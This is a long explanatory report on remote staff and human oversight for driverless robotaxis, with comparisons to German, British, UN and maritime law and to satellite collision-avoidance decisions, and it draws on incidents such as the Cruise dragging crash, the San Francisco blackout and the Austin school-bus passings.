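Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the cap were based only on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million, and Tesla would still bear a third of the fault. A judgment for Tesla would leave only McGee legally at fault.

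## Robotaxi fleets and their remote staff

A driverless taxi has nobody in the front seat to take over, or to share the blame as George McGee did. SAE classes such cars as Level 4, which means that within a set area and set conditions, the car does all the driving and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. The companies that run them still employ remote staff to answer queries the cars send. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time in February 2026, for about 3,000 cars. Waymo says that they only give advice, but at some junctions its cars have stood still until one of them answered, so the advice can work in practice as permission to move.

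### Advice and remote driving

In remote assistance, a distant person supplies information or suggests a path, and the car's software keeps control. In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes. A 2023 industry guideline separates the two jobs. Under the guideline, the software alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries and helped write the guideline, described it in a reply to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies what their remote staff were allowed to do.

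Waymo published its reply with a post, *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car meets something ambiguous, its software sends a request to an agent certified for that type of question. Agents do not watch particular cars, and they return to a general pool after answering. The requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car can reject a suggestion. In its letter to Markey, Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also says its cars settle the vast majority of their questions before an agent replies.

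About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo reserves the hardest work, such as dealing with collisions and the police, for an Event Response Team based entirely in the United States. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a member of this team can also prompt it forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says nobody has used this tool outside training. It comes close to remote driving, because a person decides that the car should move and roughly where. But at that speed a car travels only about 45 centimetres in half a second, the median time for a signal to reach the Philippines and return.

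Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. In its reply, Tesla says staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. They can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The purpose is to move a badly placed car without waiting for a Tesla employee or the emergency services to reach it.

Waymo rightly objects that remote driving is far more sensitive to transmission delay. A remote driver needs a current picture for every correction, while someone judging whether a road is closed can usually work from one that is a second old. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the replies from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

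| Company | Can a distant person drive the vehicle? | One-way delay, as the company gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, but the event team can prompt a stopped car at 2 mph | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
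| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles need help. Waymo also said its ratio of agents to vehicles was confidential, although its published figures give an average of one agent for every 43 cars. The actual ratio varies with the number of cars on the road.

### Seventy-six metres

Remote staff cannot prevent an imminent crash, however good their connection. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. At Waymo's median latency for the Philippines, signals take half a second to go both ways. If the agent needs five seconds to understand the scene and decide, the same time TCAS allows a pilot, the car travels about 76 metres in the total of 5.5 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs another 14 metres to stop. An agent could therefore prevent only collisions visible from at least about 90 metres away, and the car should have responded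 to those long before the agent did.

Moving that agent to Michigan would save 0.2 seconds, or less than three metres of travel. In remote assistance, the person's thinking time matters far more than transmission delay, though Markey's report treats that delay as a serious danger in itself. The report's concern about staff qualifications is better founded, since half of Waymo's agents need only a Philippine driving licence.

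Waymo says its remote agents are not there to avoid collisions. In Santa Monica, California, one of its cars was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and struck a student, who suffered minor injuries. An agent in Michigan became involved only after the impact, calling 911 and later giving the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Pulling over with a woman underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, according to a consent order from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. She survived with serious injuries.

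The software was pulling the car over, as a minimal risk manoeuvre normally should. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and got its own position wrong, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Cruise recalled its software the following month. The recall notice, quoted by NHTSA, described a defect that could make a car pull out of traffic after a collision when it should stay where it was.

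A remote veto would have been useless. If the car accelerated at a gentle 1 m/s² (an assumed figure), it covered the 20 feet in about 3.5 seconds. But the car had stopped before it moved those 20 feet. A rule that a car must stay still after hitting a person until someone approves its next movement would have given them time, even a minute, to look at the cameras or speak to a bystander.

Such a rule has drawbacks. The car may block a lane that an ambulance needs, and a camera may not show what is under the bumper. Waymo's cars alert remote staff to a suspected collision in about 100 milliseconds, but the company says in its letter that the cars are designed to pull over "with or without this confirmation". The letter does not explain what would keep a car still if somebody were trapped beneath it.

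Cruise's handling of the aftermath did it as much damage as the crash. On 3 October, it gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging, but its written report that day left the dragging out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended its driverless permits three weeks later. According to Cruise, the DMV's reasons included a failure to disclose the second movement at a meeting on the morning after the crash. Koopman (2024), who analysed the investigations Cruise commissioned, records that many of the company's leaders lost their jobs and that it cut its workforce by 24 per cent. The consequences fell on the company and its managers, whereas in Tempe the operator was the only person punished.

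### A queue at the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but it sometimes also asks a remote agent to confirm that the car may proceed. In response to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the cars wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

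This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and the agents fell behind. Some cars sat at dark junctions waiting for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that counted as "stoppage events", which the commission defines as at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic, not dark signals, caused some of the stops. San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars. The authority's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with Waymo's percentages.

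Waymo calls its remote agents' answers advice, but when a car won't move until an agent replies, the reply works as approval. If no reply comes, the car stays stopped, even in a junction. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Without one, a company could describe almost any stop as safe, even in the middle of a crossing. He would accept a car as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. It is doubtful whether a car that merely pauses in a traffic lane qualifies.

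If all 70 agents answered only these requests, and each request took 30 seconds, they would clear 140 a minute. If 1,000 requests arrived at once, the last car in the queue would wait about seven minutes. Any car with more than 280 requests ahead of it would wait longer than the commission's two minutes.

Requests did not arrive all at once, however, and a car that is waiting cannot send another. A better model has *N* cars that each drive for *d* minutes between requests and then wait *w* minutes for an answer. When the agents are fully occupied and clear *c* requests a minute:

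*N* ÷ (*d* + *w*) = *c*

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car reaches a dark signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation every time. With *c* = 140, the wait is about 2.7 minutes, so the cars spend nearly half their time standing still. If they ask at every second signal instead, they send about 123 requests a minute and the queue almost disappears. Waymo could shorten the queue as much by employing about 115 agents instead of 70, but it would rarely need all of them except on the day of the blackout.

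Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's first account of the blackout, says that Waymo introduced these requests during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and less need to request confirmation. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

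Zoox also adjusts the demand on its remote staff. In its reply to Markey, it says that it monitors how busy they are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary. Remote driving on Tesla's model would have helped much less in San Francisco, because each stranded car would have occupied one staff member until it had been moved, when the company was already short of staff.

Whether Waymo should drop most of these confirmations depends on how often an agent looks at a junction and tells the car not to go. If this happens once in a hundred requests, the confirmations may be preventing crashes, but if it almost never happens, they cost a lot and protect almost nobody. Outsiders cannot judge because Waymo treats the share of requests in which an agent changes the car's plan as a trade secret.

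### The wrong answer in Austin

Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. By December 2025, officials there had reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars passing a stopped bus since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 cars to update their software.

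Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one such incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus, and the Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

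The car stopped correctly, waited, and moved only after the agent replied, which strongly suggests that the agent's wrong answer contributed to this passing. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The wrong answer may not explain the other passings, and it is not known how many of them involved a remote agent. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another passing on 25 March.

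Markey's report cites the Austin case against the companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice. The assurance is reasonable when an agent suggests a path, because the sensors can detect, for example, a cyclist in the way and the software can reject the suggestion. It is weak when the software requests a fact it cannot determine itself, as in Austin, because the software then has little basis for rejecting the answer.

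The report also raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Someone working in Michigan is unlikely to have lacked a licence, and a delay of 150 milliseconds could hardly have hidden stop arms that stayed out throughout the exchange. A poor camera angle or haste is more plausible, although there is no direct evidence of either. Waymo assesses its agents on how quickly and accurately they handle requests. After a mistake, it immediately withdraws the agent's certification until the agent has been retrained.

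The car was stationary and could have waited for the bus to leave. A wrong "no" sends the car past children who may be crossing the road, while a wrong "yes" holds up an empty taxi for a minute. Waymo could therefore have a second agent confirm any answer that lets a car pass what may be a school bus. This would double the work for those requests, which is manageable on an ordinary morning, but the same precaution at every dark signal would have made December's queue worse.

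Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional reported none. Waymo, writing five weeks after the bus incident, declined to answer, citing confidentiality.

### What police and firefighters can do

During the blackout, at least three Waymo cars obstructed the emergency services. SFCTA reports that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and that firefighters were blocked on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

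An officer can move a human driver along with a wave of the hand and has the law behind the gesture. With a driverless car, the officer has the same authority but needs something else to work as well:

| What responders can do | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Signal with hands, lights, flares or cones | The car's software has to recognise the signal |
| Telephone the company, or speak to its staff through the car | A person has to answer |
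| Switch off the automation and move the car themselves | Someone on the scene needs the training and the time |
| Tell the company to keep its fleet out of an area | The company has to pass the order to its cars quickly |

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. During the blackout, first responders moved at least two of the cars by hand. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that this was not the responders' job. Waymo's representatives agreed and apologised for the disruption.

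Closing an area to the fleet should be the most efficient method, because one message can redirect every car before it arrives. In 2025, dispatchers in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix sent these messages by email. Marketplace's *How do we keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025) quotes a Seattle transport official who called what happened after that "a little bit of a black box", because cities could not tell whether the companies were able to use the information. A city like Seattle can have 800 emergency dispatches a day.

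California has since turned the request into an order. Under AB 1777, a 2024 statute whose main provisions took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can send a company an electronic boundary around an incident, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. Cars without a human operator on board must also carry a two-way voice link so that responders at the scene can speak to remote staff. Two minutes is much better than 53, but a car driving at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so some cars will still reach the scene before the order reaches them and will have to recognise the fire engines themselves.

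### State rules and a federal warning

AB 1777 also lets a police officer who has no driver to ticket issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The DMV's rules for testing driverless cars already require companies to maintain a communication link with each car, train their remote operators and give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicles. Nuro told Markey that the DMV reviews its California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. Another California law, SB 1246, does not take effect until July 2028.

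Texas regulates the company more than its staff. A 2025 statute, SB 2807, requires commercial driverless vehicles to have state authorisation, which the state can suspend if the vehicles endanger the public. The company must also submit a plan explaining how first responders can contact its support staff and get a vehicle off the road. For traffic offences, Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. On that basis, Waymo, not the agent, would have committed the offence in Austin, even if the agent's "No" caused it.

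German law requires a human "technical supervisor" for such vehicles, but Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. The closest thing to federal intervention is a letter NHTSA (2026) sent to developers on 8 July, in which the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. They had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the defence that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

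The letter told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month, where they would present their solutions. It also said that NHTSA would keep using its enforcement powers against companies that did not address significant safety concerns. It set no deadline for a fix and no limit on how long a responder may have to wait for an answer. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct an emergency can face fines or jail, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for doing the same.

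The companies would prefer to avoid detailed regulation of these matters. In January, Waymo told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking, because the cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and improvements were already under way. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set federal standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff and for transmission delay, and require companies to report on their operations. The reporting requirement may prove the most useful part, since the delays that stranded cars in San Francisco came from a shortage of people to answer, which a limit on transmission delay would not have fixed.

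## Who answers for a vehicle with no driver: German, British and maritime law

Unlike US federal law, Germany's Road Traffic Act has defined the job of a driverless vehicle's remote staff since 2021. It requires a human "technical supervisor" and lists what this person must do before approving a manoeuvre. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mostly holds companies responsible instead. At sea, a new international code still makes a master responsible for the ship but allows the master to work ashore.

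### Germany: the vehicle stops, then asks

Sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act took effect on 28 July 2021, according to Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021). They allow Level 4 vehicles on public roads in areas that the state authorities have approved. Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a lorry that is unloading, and can pass it only by crossing a solid centre line. The Act provides for this sequence:

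1. The shuttle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it stops in the safest place it can reach. The Act calls this a "minimal risk state".
2. It alerts the supervisor, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene.
3. The supervisor evaluates the proposal, and releases it if the data allow a proper assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
4. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre by itself.

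The supervisor can also deactivate the shuttle at any time. The legal text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, defines the job by these two powers, releasing manoeuvres and deactivating the vehicle.

When the software cannot work out a manoeuvre, the supervisor may specify one. The vehicle must check it and refuse if it would endanger other road users, according to Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving*, written while the law was still a bill. The German Federal Government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice* states that the vehicle's own functions, not the supervisor, do all the steering. In 2024 Germany drafted a separate ordinance for vehicles driven remotely by a person.

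Neither ordinary driving nor emergency braking needs approval. According to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), the supervisor is not a substitute for a driver and has no duty to watch the vehicle constantly.

Under the German Act, the vehicle stops before requesting a decision from its supervisor. This solves the problem of the invented cargo aircraft, whose supervisor had too little time to judge a turn. If nobody answers, the vehicle stays where it is, so a slow answer causes an obstruction instead of a collision. An obstruction can still be serious, as it was with Waymo's cars at San Francisco's dark traffic lights, and the Act sets no maximum time for an answer.

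### Keeper, supervisor and manufacturer

German traffic law places many duties on a vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, who is usually but not always the owner. The rules for driverless vehicles divide the work as follows:

| Party | Main duties | Liability to an injured person |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper | Maintain the vehicle's systems, provide technical supervision and insure the supervisor | Strict, so the injured person need not prove fault |
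| Technical supervisor | Evaluate and release manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle when alerted, and contact passengers after a stop | Only if at fault |
| Manufacturer | Assess the risks, protect the electronics and the radio link against attack, and offer training | For a defective product or negligence |

The keeper can supervise the vehicle or delegate the task. The Library of Congress (2021) notes that the keeper must buy additional liability insurance for the supervisor. This insurance protects a modestly paid employee from a ruinous claim and gives the victim an insurer who can pay it.

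The Act's definition requires only that the supervisor be a natural person, so a company or a second computer cannot be one. An implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), adds requirements for supervisors, keepers and manufacturers. Parliament last amended it in May 2026.

It is not publicly clear how many vehicles operate under technical supervision in 2026. Industry finds the system hard to expand. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for a single national body to approve operating areas, a simpler procedure for enlarging them, and supervision rules that work for larger fleets. The last request needs care because a supervisor with a queue of stopped vehicles has a reason to approve manoeuvres quickly, and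 the value of an approval depends on the supervisor checking properly.

### Britain puts a company in the driver's place

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle if it can travel autonomously, "safely and legally", in a given location and given circumstances. The authorisation must specify where the vehicle may drive itself, how its self-driving feature switches on and off, and whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The safety standard for authorised vehicles is at least that of careful and competent human drivers.

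Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle travels without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. The Act makes it an offence to use a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight.

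A user-in-charge sits in the vehicle, in a position to control it, while the feature drives. They commit no offence through the way the vehicle is driven, so if the vehicle runs a red light, the company must answer for it. This immunity doesn't cover the user's condition or qualifications, so a drunk or unlicensed user-in-charge can still be guilty. A user who ignores a demand to take over also loses the immunity once the time allowed runs out.

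The immunity can continue after a handover. If the car returns control as it speeds towards a junction, the user can still be immune for an offence caused by what the car did earlier, unless the user's own driving then falls below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". This partly protects people who take the wheel before they understand the scene, a danger that the ten-second handover in UN Regulation 157 does not remove. But a court would have to decide how much a careful driver should have understood after, say, two seconds.

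British law can also hold more senior people in a company responsible than the prosecution in Tempe did. Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK* describes a liability regime that covers senior decision-makers at self-driving entities and operators. For example, they can face criminal charges over safety information that their company falsified or withheld.

Much of this is not yet in force. The provisions on users-in-charge did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* calls the legislation "light on detail" and predicts that ministers will need to make several sets of regulations before liability is clear.

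### What the UN regulation leaves to national law

The UN rules for automated driving systems are also not yet binding. The vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and a notice from the United Nations (2026) lists them as draft Regulation No. 185. The Secretary-General received the text on 28 July. Unless enough countries object within six months of the notice, the text will then count as adopted, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

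The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and show that their driving system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A parallel global text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires them to combine virtual, track and road tests in their evidence and to keep monitoring their vehicles in use. Late changes to the regulation altered its requirements for fallback and data recording.

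GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists no duties for remote staff in its summaries of either text. The regulation covers vehicle approval, so it can require a manufacturer to design a reliable alert for a remote supervisor, but it does not determine who is legally responsible if the supervisor misreads it. UN News presented the rules as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. They may do so for vehicle design, but a company with one internationally approved van would still need a technical supervisor in Germany and a licensed operator in Britain.

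### Every ship keeps a master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and invited governments to apply it from 1 July. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships on which software or remote staff perform functions a crew would otherwise handle. It is not mandatory and sets out what ships and companies "should" do. IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code in 2030 and bring it into force in 2032, although several delegations thought 2036 more realistic, according to its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session*.

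Every ship should have a human master, even if it sails itself. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over. The chapter on manning doesn't limit how many ships one master may command at once.

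The Code gives masters two kinds of control:

- **Before the voyage:** the software should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct.
- **Under way:** the master should have the means to intervene. The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and able to take effect immediately.

Avoiding a collision falls somewhere between the two. The navigation software may change course by itself, within the conditions set by the ship's approval. It should also alert the master if circumstances require a deviation from the voyage plan. The Code does not specify when a deviation becomes a change to the plan, which the master would have to approve first.

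There is usually more time at sea. If two ships approached head-on at 15 knots each, they would close half a nautical mile every minute. If they detected each other at eight miles and had to turn before they were two miles apart, the master would have 12 minutes. That is plenty of time to judge a proposed turn, but it may not be enough to take over a ship the master has not been following, since Bainbridge's plant operators gave themselves at least 15 minutes. Yet under the Code, crew and remote operators are expected to be always able and prepared to take over autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", which somebody commanding several ships at once could hardly promise.

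NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* argues that operating a ship without human involvement would contradict the IMO's claim to keep people at the centre of maritime operations, while a ship that depends on people may not be autonomous in the Code's sense. The Code seems to accept that ships will depend on people, since it states that operating without any human interaction has limitations. The centre also questions how the Code relates to the law of the sea, because the IMO committee that wrote it is a technical body. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each ship to be in the charge of a qualified master and officers, but it does not specify whether they may work from an office.

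### Collision rules written for eyes and ears

The Code requires autonomous ships to comply with the 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) and gives them no privilege over conventional ships, so an officer on a conventional ship can expect an autonomous one to give way when the rules require it. This is sensible, because two sets of rules would risk the kind of mismatch that caused the Überlingen collision.

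COLREG assumes a person on the bridge. Rule 5 requires a proper lookout "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". The Code requires the navigation system to monitor everything necessary for safe navigation, but does not specify whether cameras and microphones count as sight and hearing.

The question matters because COLREG has different rules for ships in sight of one another, and ships count as in sight only if one can observe the other visually. When two power-driven ships in sight of one another are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other must normally hold its course. When ships cannot see each other in fog, each must take avoiding action if a close encounter is developing.

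Suppose an autonomous ship detects a trawler through haze with an infrared camera, while the trawler's skipper can detect the ship only by radar. If the software treats the camera image as a visual sighting, the ship may hold its course and wait for the trawler to give way. The skipper, following the rules for fog, expects both vessels to act. The Code calls for timely action, based on an assessment of the risk, that doesn't create another intolerable danger. A cautious designer would have the software assume the worse case, but the Code doesn't specifically require this.

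### One frozen picture under three laws

In a hypothetical case, a driverless delivery van stops behind a skip that blocks its lane and proposes crossing the centre line to pass it. The front camera has frozen, so the van's software and the supervisor are both using a 40-second-old image of an empty oncoming lane. The supervisor studies the image for eight seconds and approves. The van pulls out and hits a motorcyclist. In a similar case at sea, an uncrewed cargo ship uses equally outdated data to propose a turn round an anchored barge. A remote operator approves the turn, and the ship hits a fishing boat.

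The approval added little protection in either case, because the person relied on the same data as the machine. Suppose 1,000 of a fleet's proposals are dangerous, 500 because the software planned badly and 500 because its data were wrong. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of the bad plans and none of the data errors stops 450 of the 1,000. Germany's rule that a vehicle must reject a dangerous instruction wouldn't help either if the vehicle checked the instruction against the same frozen image.

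| | Germany | Britain, once the Act is in force | At sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim? | The keeper's insurer, without proof of fault | The van's insurer | The shipowner, if the victim can show fault |
| Who answers for the approval? | The supervisor, if negligent | The licensed operator | The master |
| Who answers for the bad data? | The manufacturer, if the product was defective | The self-driving entity | Unclear |

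In Germany, the supervisor's liability is uncertain. The Act allows a supervisor to release a manoeuvre that does not endanger traffic, but this manoeuvre did endanger it. The Act leaves open whether danger is judged by the facts or by what the supervisor could see. Under ordinary negligence law, the test is what a careful person would have noticed, which should clear the supervisor unless the screen showed some sign of the fault, such as a stopped clock.

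The burden of proof could matter just as much. Section 18 of the Road Traffic Act presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but an autonomous van has no driver. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, considers applying the section to the keeper by analogy. Applying it to the supervisor would be harsher, because the supervisor would have to prove that a picture supplied by somebody else looked convincing.

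The motorcyclist gets compensation either way, and the keeper's insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Criminal liability may fall mainly on the supervisor, because German criminal law punishes people, not companies, and the supervisor is the easiest person to identify, having approved the manoeuvre. An engineer who failed to add an alarm for a frozen camera might be more to blame, but a prosecutor would have to trace that decision through a large company. The German scheme could therefore create a moral crumple zone even though it insures the supervisor well.

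Under the British Act, the self-driving entity is responsible for the bad data and the operator for the approval. If these are different companies, the entity can blame the operator for trusting a camera it did not build, and the operator can blame the entity for relying on staff it did not train. Under a 2018 statute on automated vehicles, the insurer pays the motorcyclist before that dispute is settled and can then claim from whoever was responsible.

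The supervisor's position in Britain is less certain. The Act treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A supervisor who approves a manoeuvre and moves on to the next request is probably neither controlling nor monitoring the van in that sense. But a supervisor may be monitoring it if they watch it all the way round the skip, ready to stop it. The van might then no longer count as autonomous, and the supervisor could not claim the user's immunity, which covers only people inside the vehicle. Parliament is very unlikely to have intended to put the more careful supervisor in a weaker legal position.

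At sea, the master is responsible for safe operation at all times, which suggests that the master answers even for a turn that a remote operator approved. But the Code doesn't define "responsible", and IMO decided that no separate provisions on delegating a master's duties were needed at this stage. Under the Code, remote operators should receive accurate information, and software should be traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it, but the Code doesn't specify which of them answers for the data.

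The fishing boat's crew could also be worse off than the motorcyclist. Under the 1910 convention on ship collisions, the ship at fault pays for the damage. But if the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, those who suffered the damage bear it themselves. A collision caused by a camera that froze without anyone's negligence could count as an accident. In Germany, the same camera failure would leave the vehicle's keeper liable.

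Much would depend on who could prove what the screen had shown. The Code recommends that ships keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions and remote operations. Germany's list of data that the keeper must store includes the time of each approval and the delay on the radio link, but does not expressly include the picture that the supervisor saw.

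## How space agencies decide on a manoeuvre, and what a crew can abort

Satellite operators often have several days to decide whether to dodge another object, whereas the master of an autonomous ship might have 12 minutes to judge a turn. At first the operators know only roughly where the object will be, so they work with an estimated probability of collision, which changes as radars and telescopes collect more data. On the International Space Station, ground controllers run the avoidance manoeuvre and the crew may have to take shelter. Crews have more direct control during dockings, when they can stop an approaching spacecraft or, in some designs, steer it themselves.

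### From a warning to a burn

Space agencies call a predicted close approach a conjunction. In its collision avoidance handbook, NASA (2026) divides the response into screening, risk assessment and mitigation.

The US Space Force screens working satellites up to three times a day by comparing their predicted paths with a catalogue of tracked objects. Its software moves an imaginary volume along each satellite's path and reports any object that enters the volume. Operators help by supplying an ephemeris, a file of the satellite's predicted positions that includes any planned manoeuvres. For low orbits, NASA recommends that the file cover the next seven days.

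The operator, not the Space Force, assesses how dangerous each conjunction is, or has a specialist do it. At NASA, a team at the Goddard Space Flight Center does this for uncrewed spacecraft, and trajectory officers in Houston do it for the space station. NASA holds that operators whose satellites can manoeuvre have a responsibility to act when the risk is high enough. If the other object is also a working satellite, the two operators have to agree which one will move.

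Operators usually reduce the risk of a collision by firing the satellite's thrusters, and an early burn can be much smaller than a late one. Over whole orbits, a small push along the direction of travel shifts a satellite by roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the time since the burn. Moving it one kilometre takes a change of about 4 millimetres per second if the operator acts a day ahead, but 46 millimetres per second if the operator acts two hours ahead. However, the estimated risk of most conjunctions falls as tracking improves, so an operator who waits may be able to cancel the burn.

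A burn that avoids one object can steer the satellite towards another. NASA therefore advises operators to send the new path for screening before they commit to it. The burn should reduce the probability of the original collision to about 3 in a million without raising any other above 1 in 10,000. Because the Space Force screens every eight hours, a file that just misses one round can take up to 16 hours to process. The operator also has to upload the commands while the satellite passes over a ground station. These delays determine what NASA calls the "maneuver commitment point", the last moment when the operator can decide to move the satellite and still have time to do it.

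### Who says go

The usual threshold for action is a collision probability above 1 in 10,000, but exceeding it does not automatically trigger a manoeuvre. At the European Space Agency (ESA), several teams typically start preparing one (Oktenli, 2026, *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*), but they can still decide against the burn.

The German Space Operations Center works in a similar way. According to *Collision avoidance*, an overview from the German aerospace centre (DLR), software already handles most of the analysis and can optimise the burn, but many organisations leave the final decision to analysts on call around the clock. They could lose the satellite if the decision is wrong, and unnecessary burns use fuel and interrupt the mission. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, these organisations have automated gathering and analysing information but not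 making the decision.

In *CAMmary*, a review of ways to plan avoidance manoeuvres, Pavanello, De Maria and colleagues (2025) expect that keeping a person in every decision will soon become unsustainable. By 2023, the Space Force was producing about 600,000 conjunction messages a day, three times as many as in 2020.

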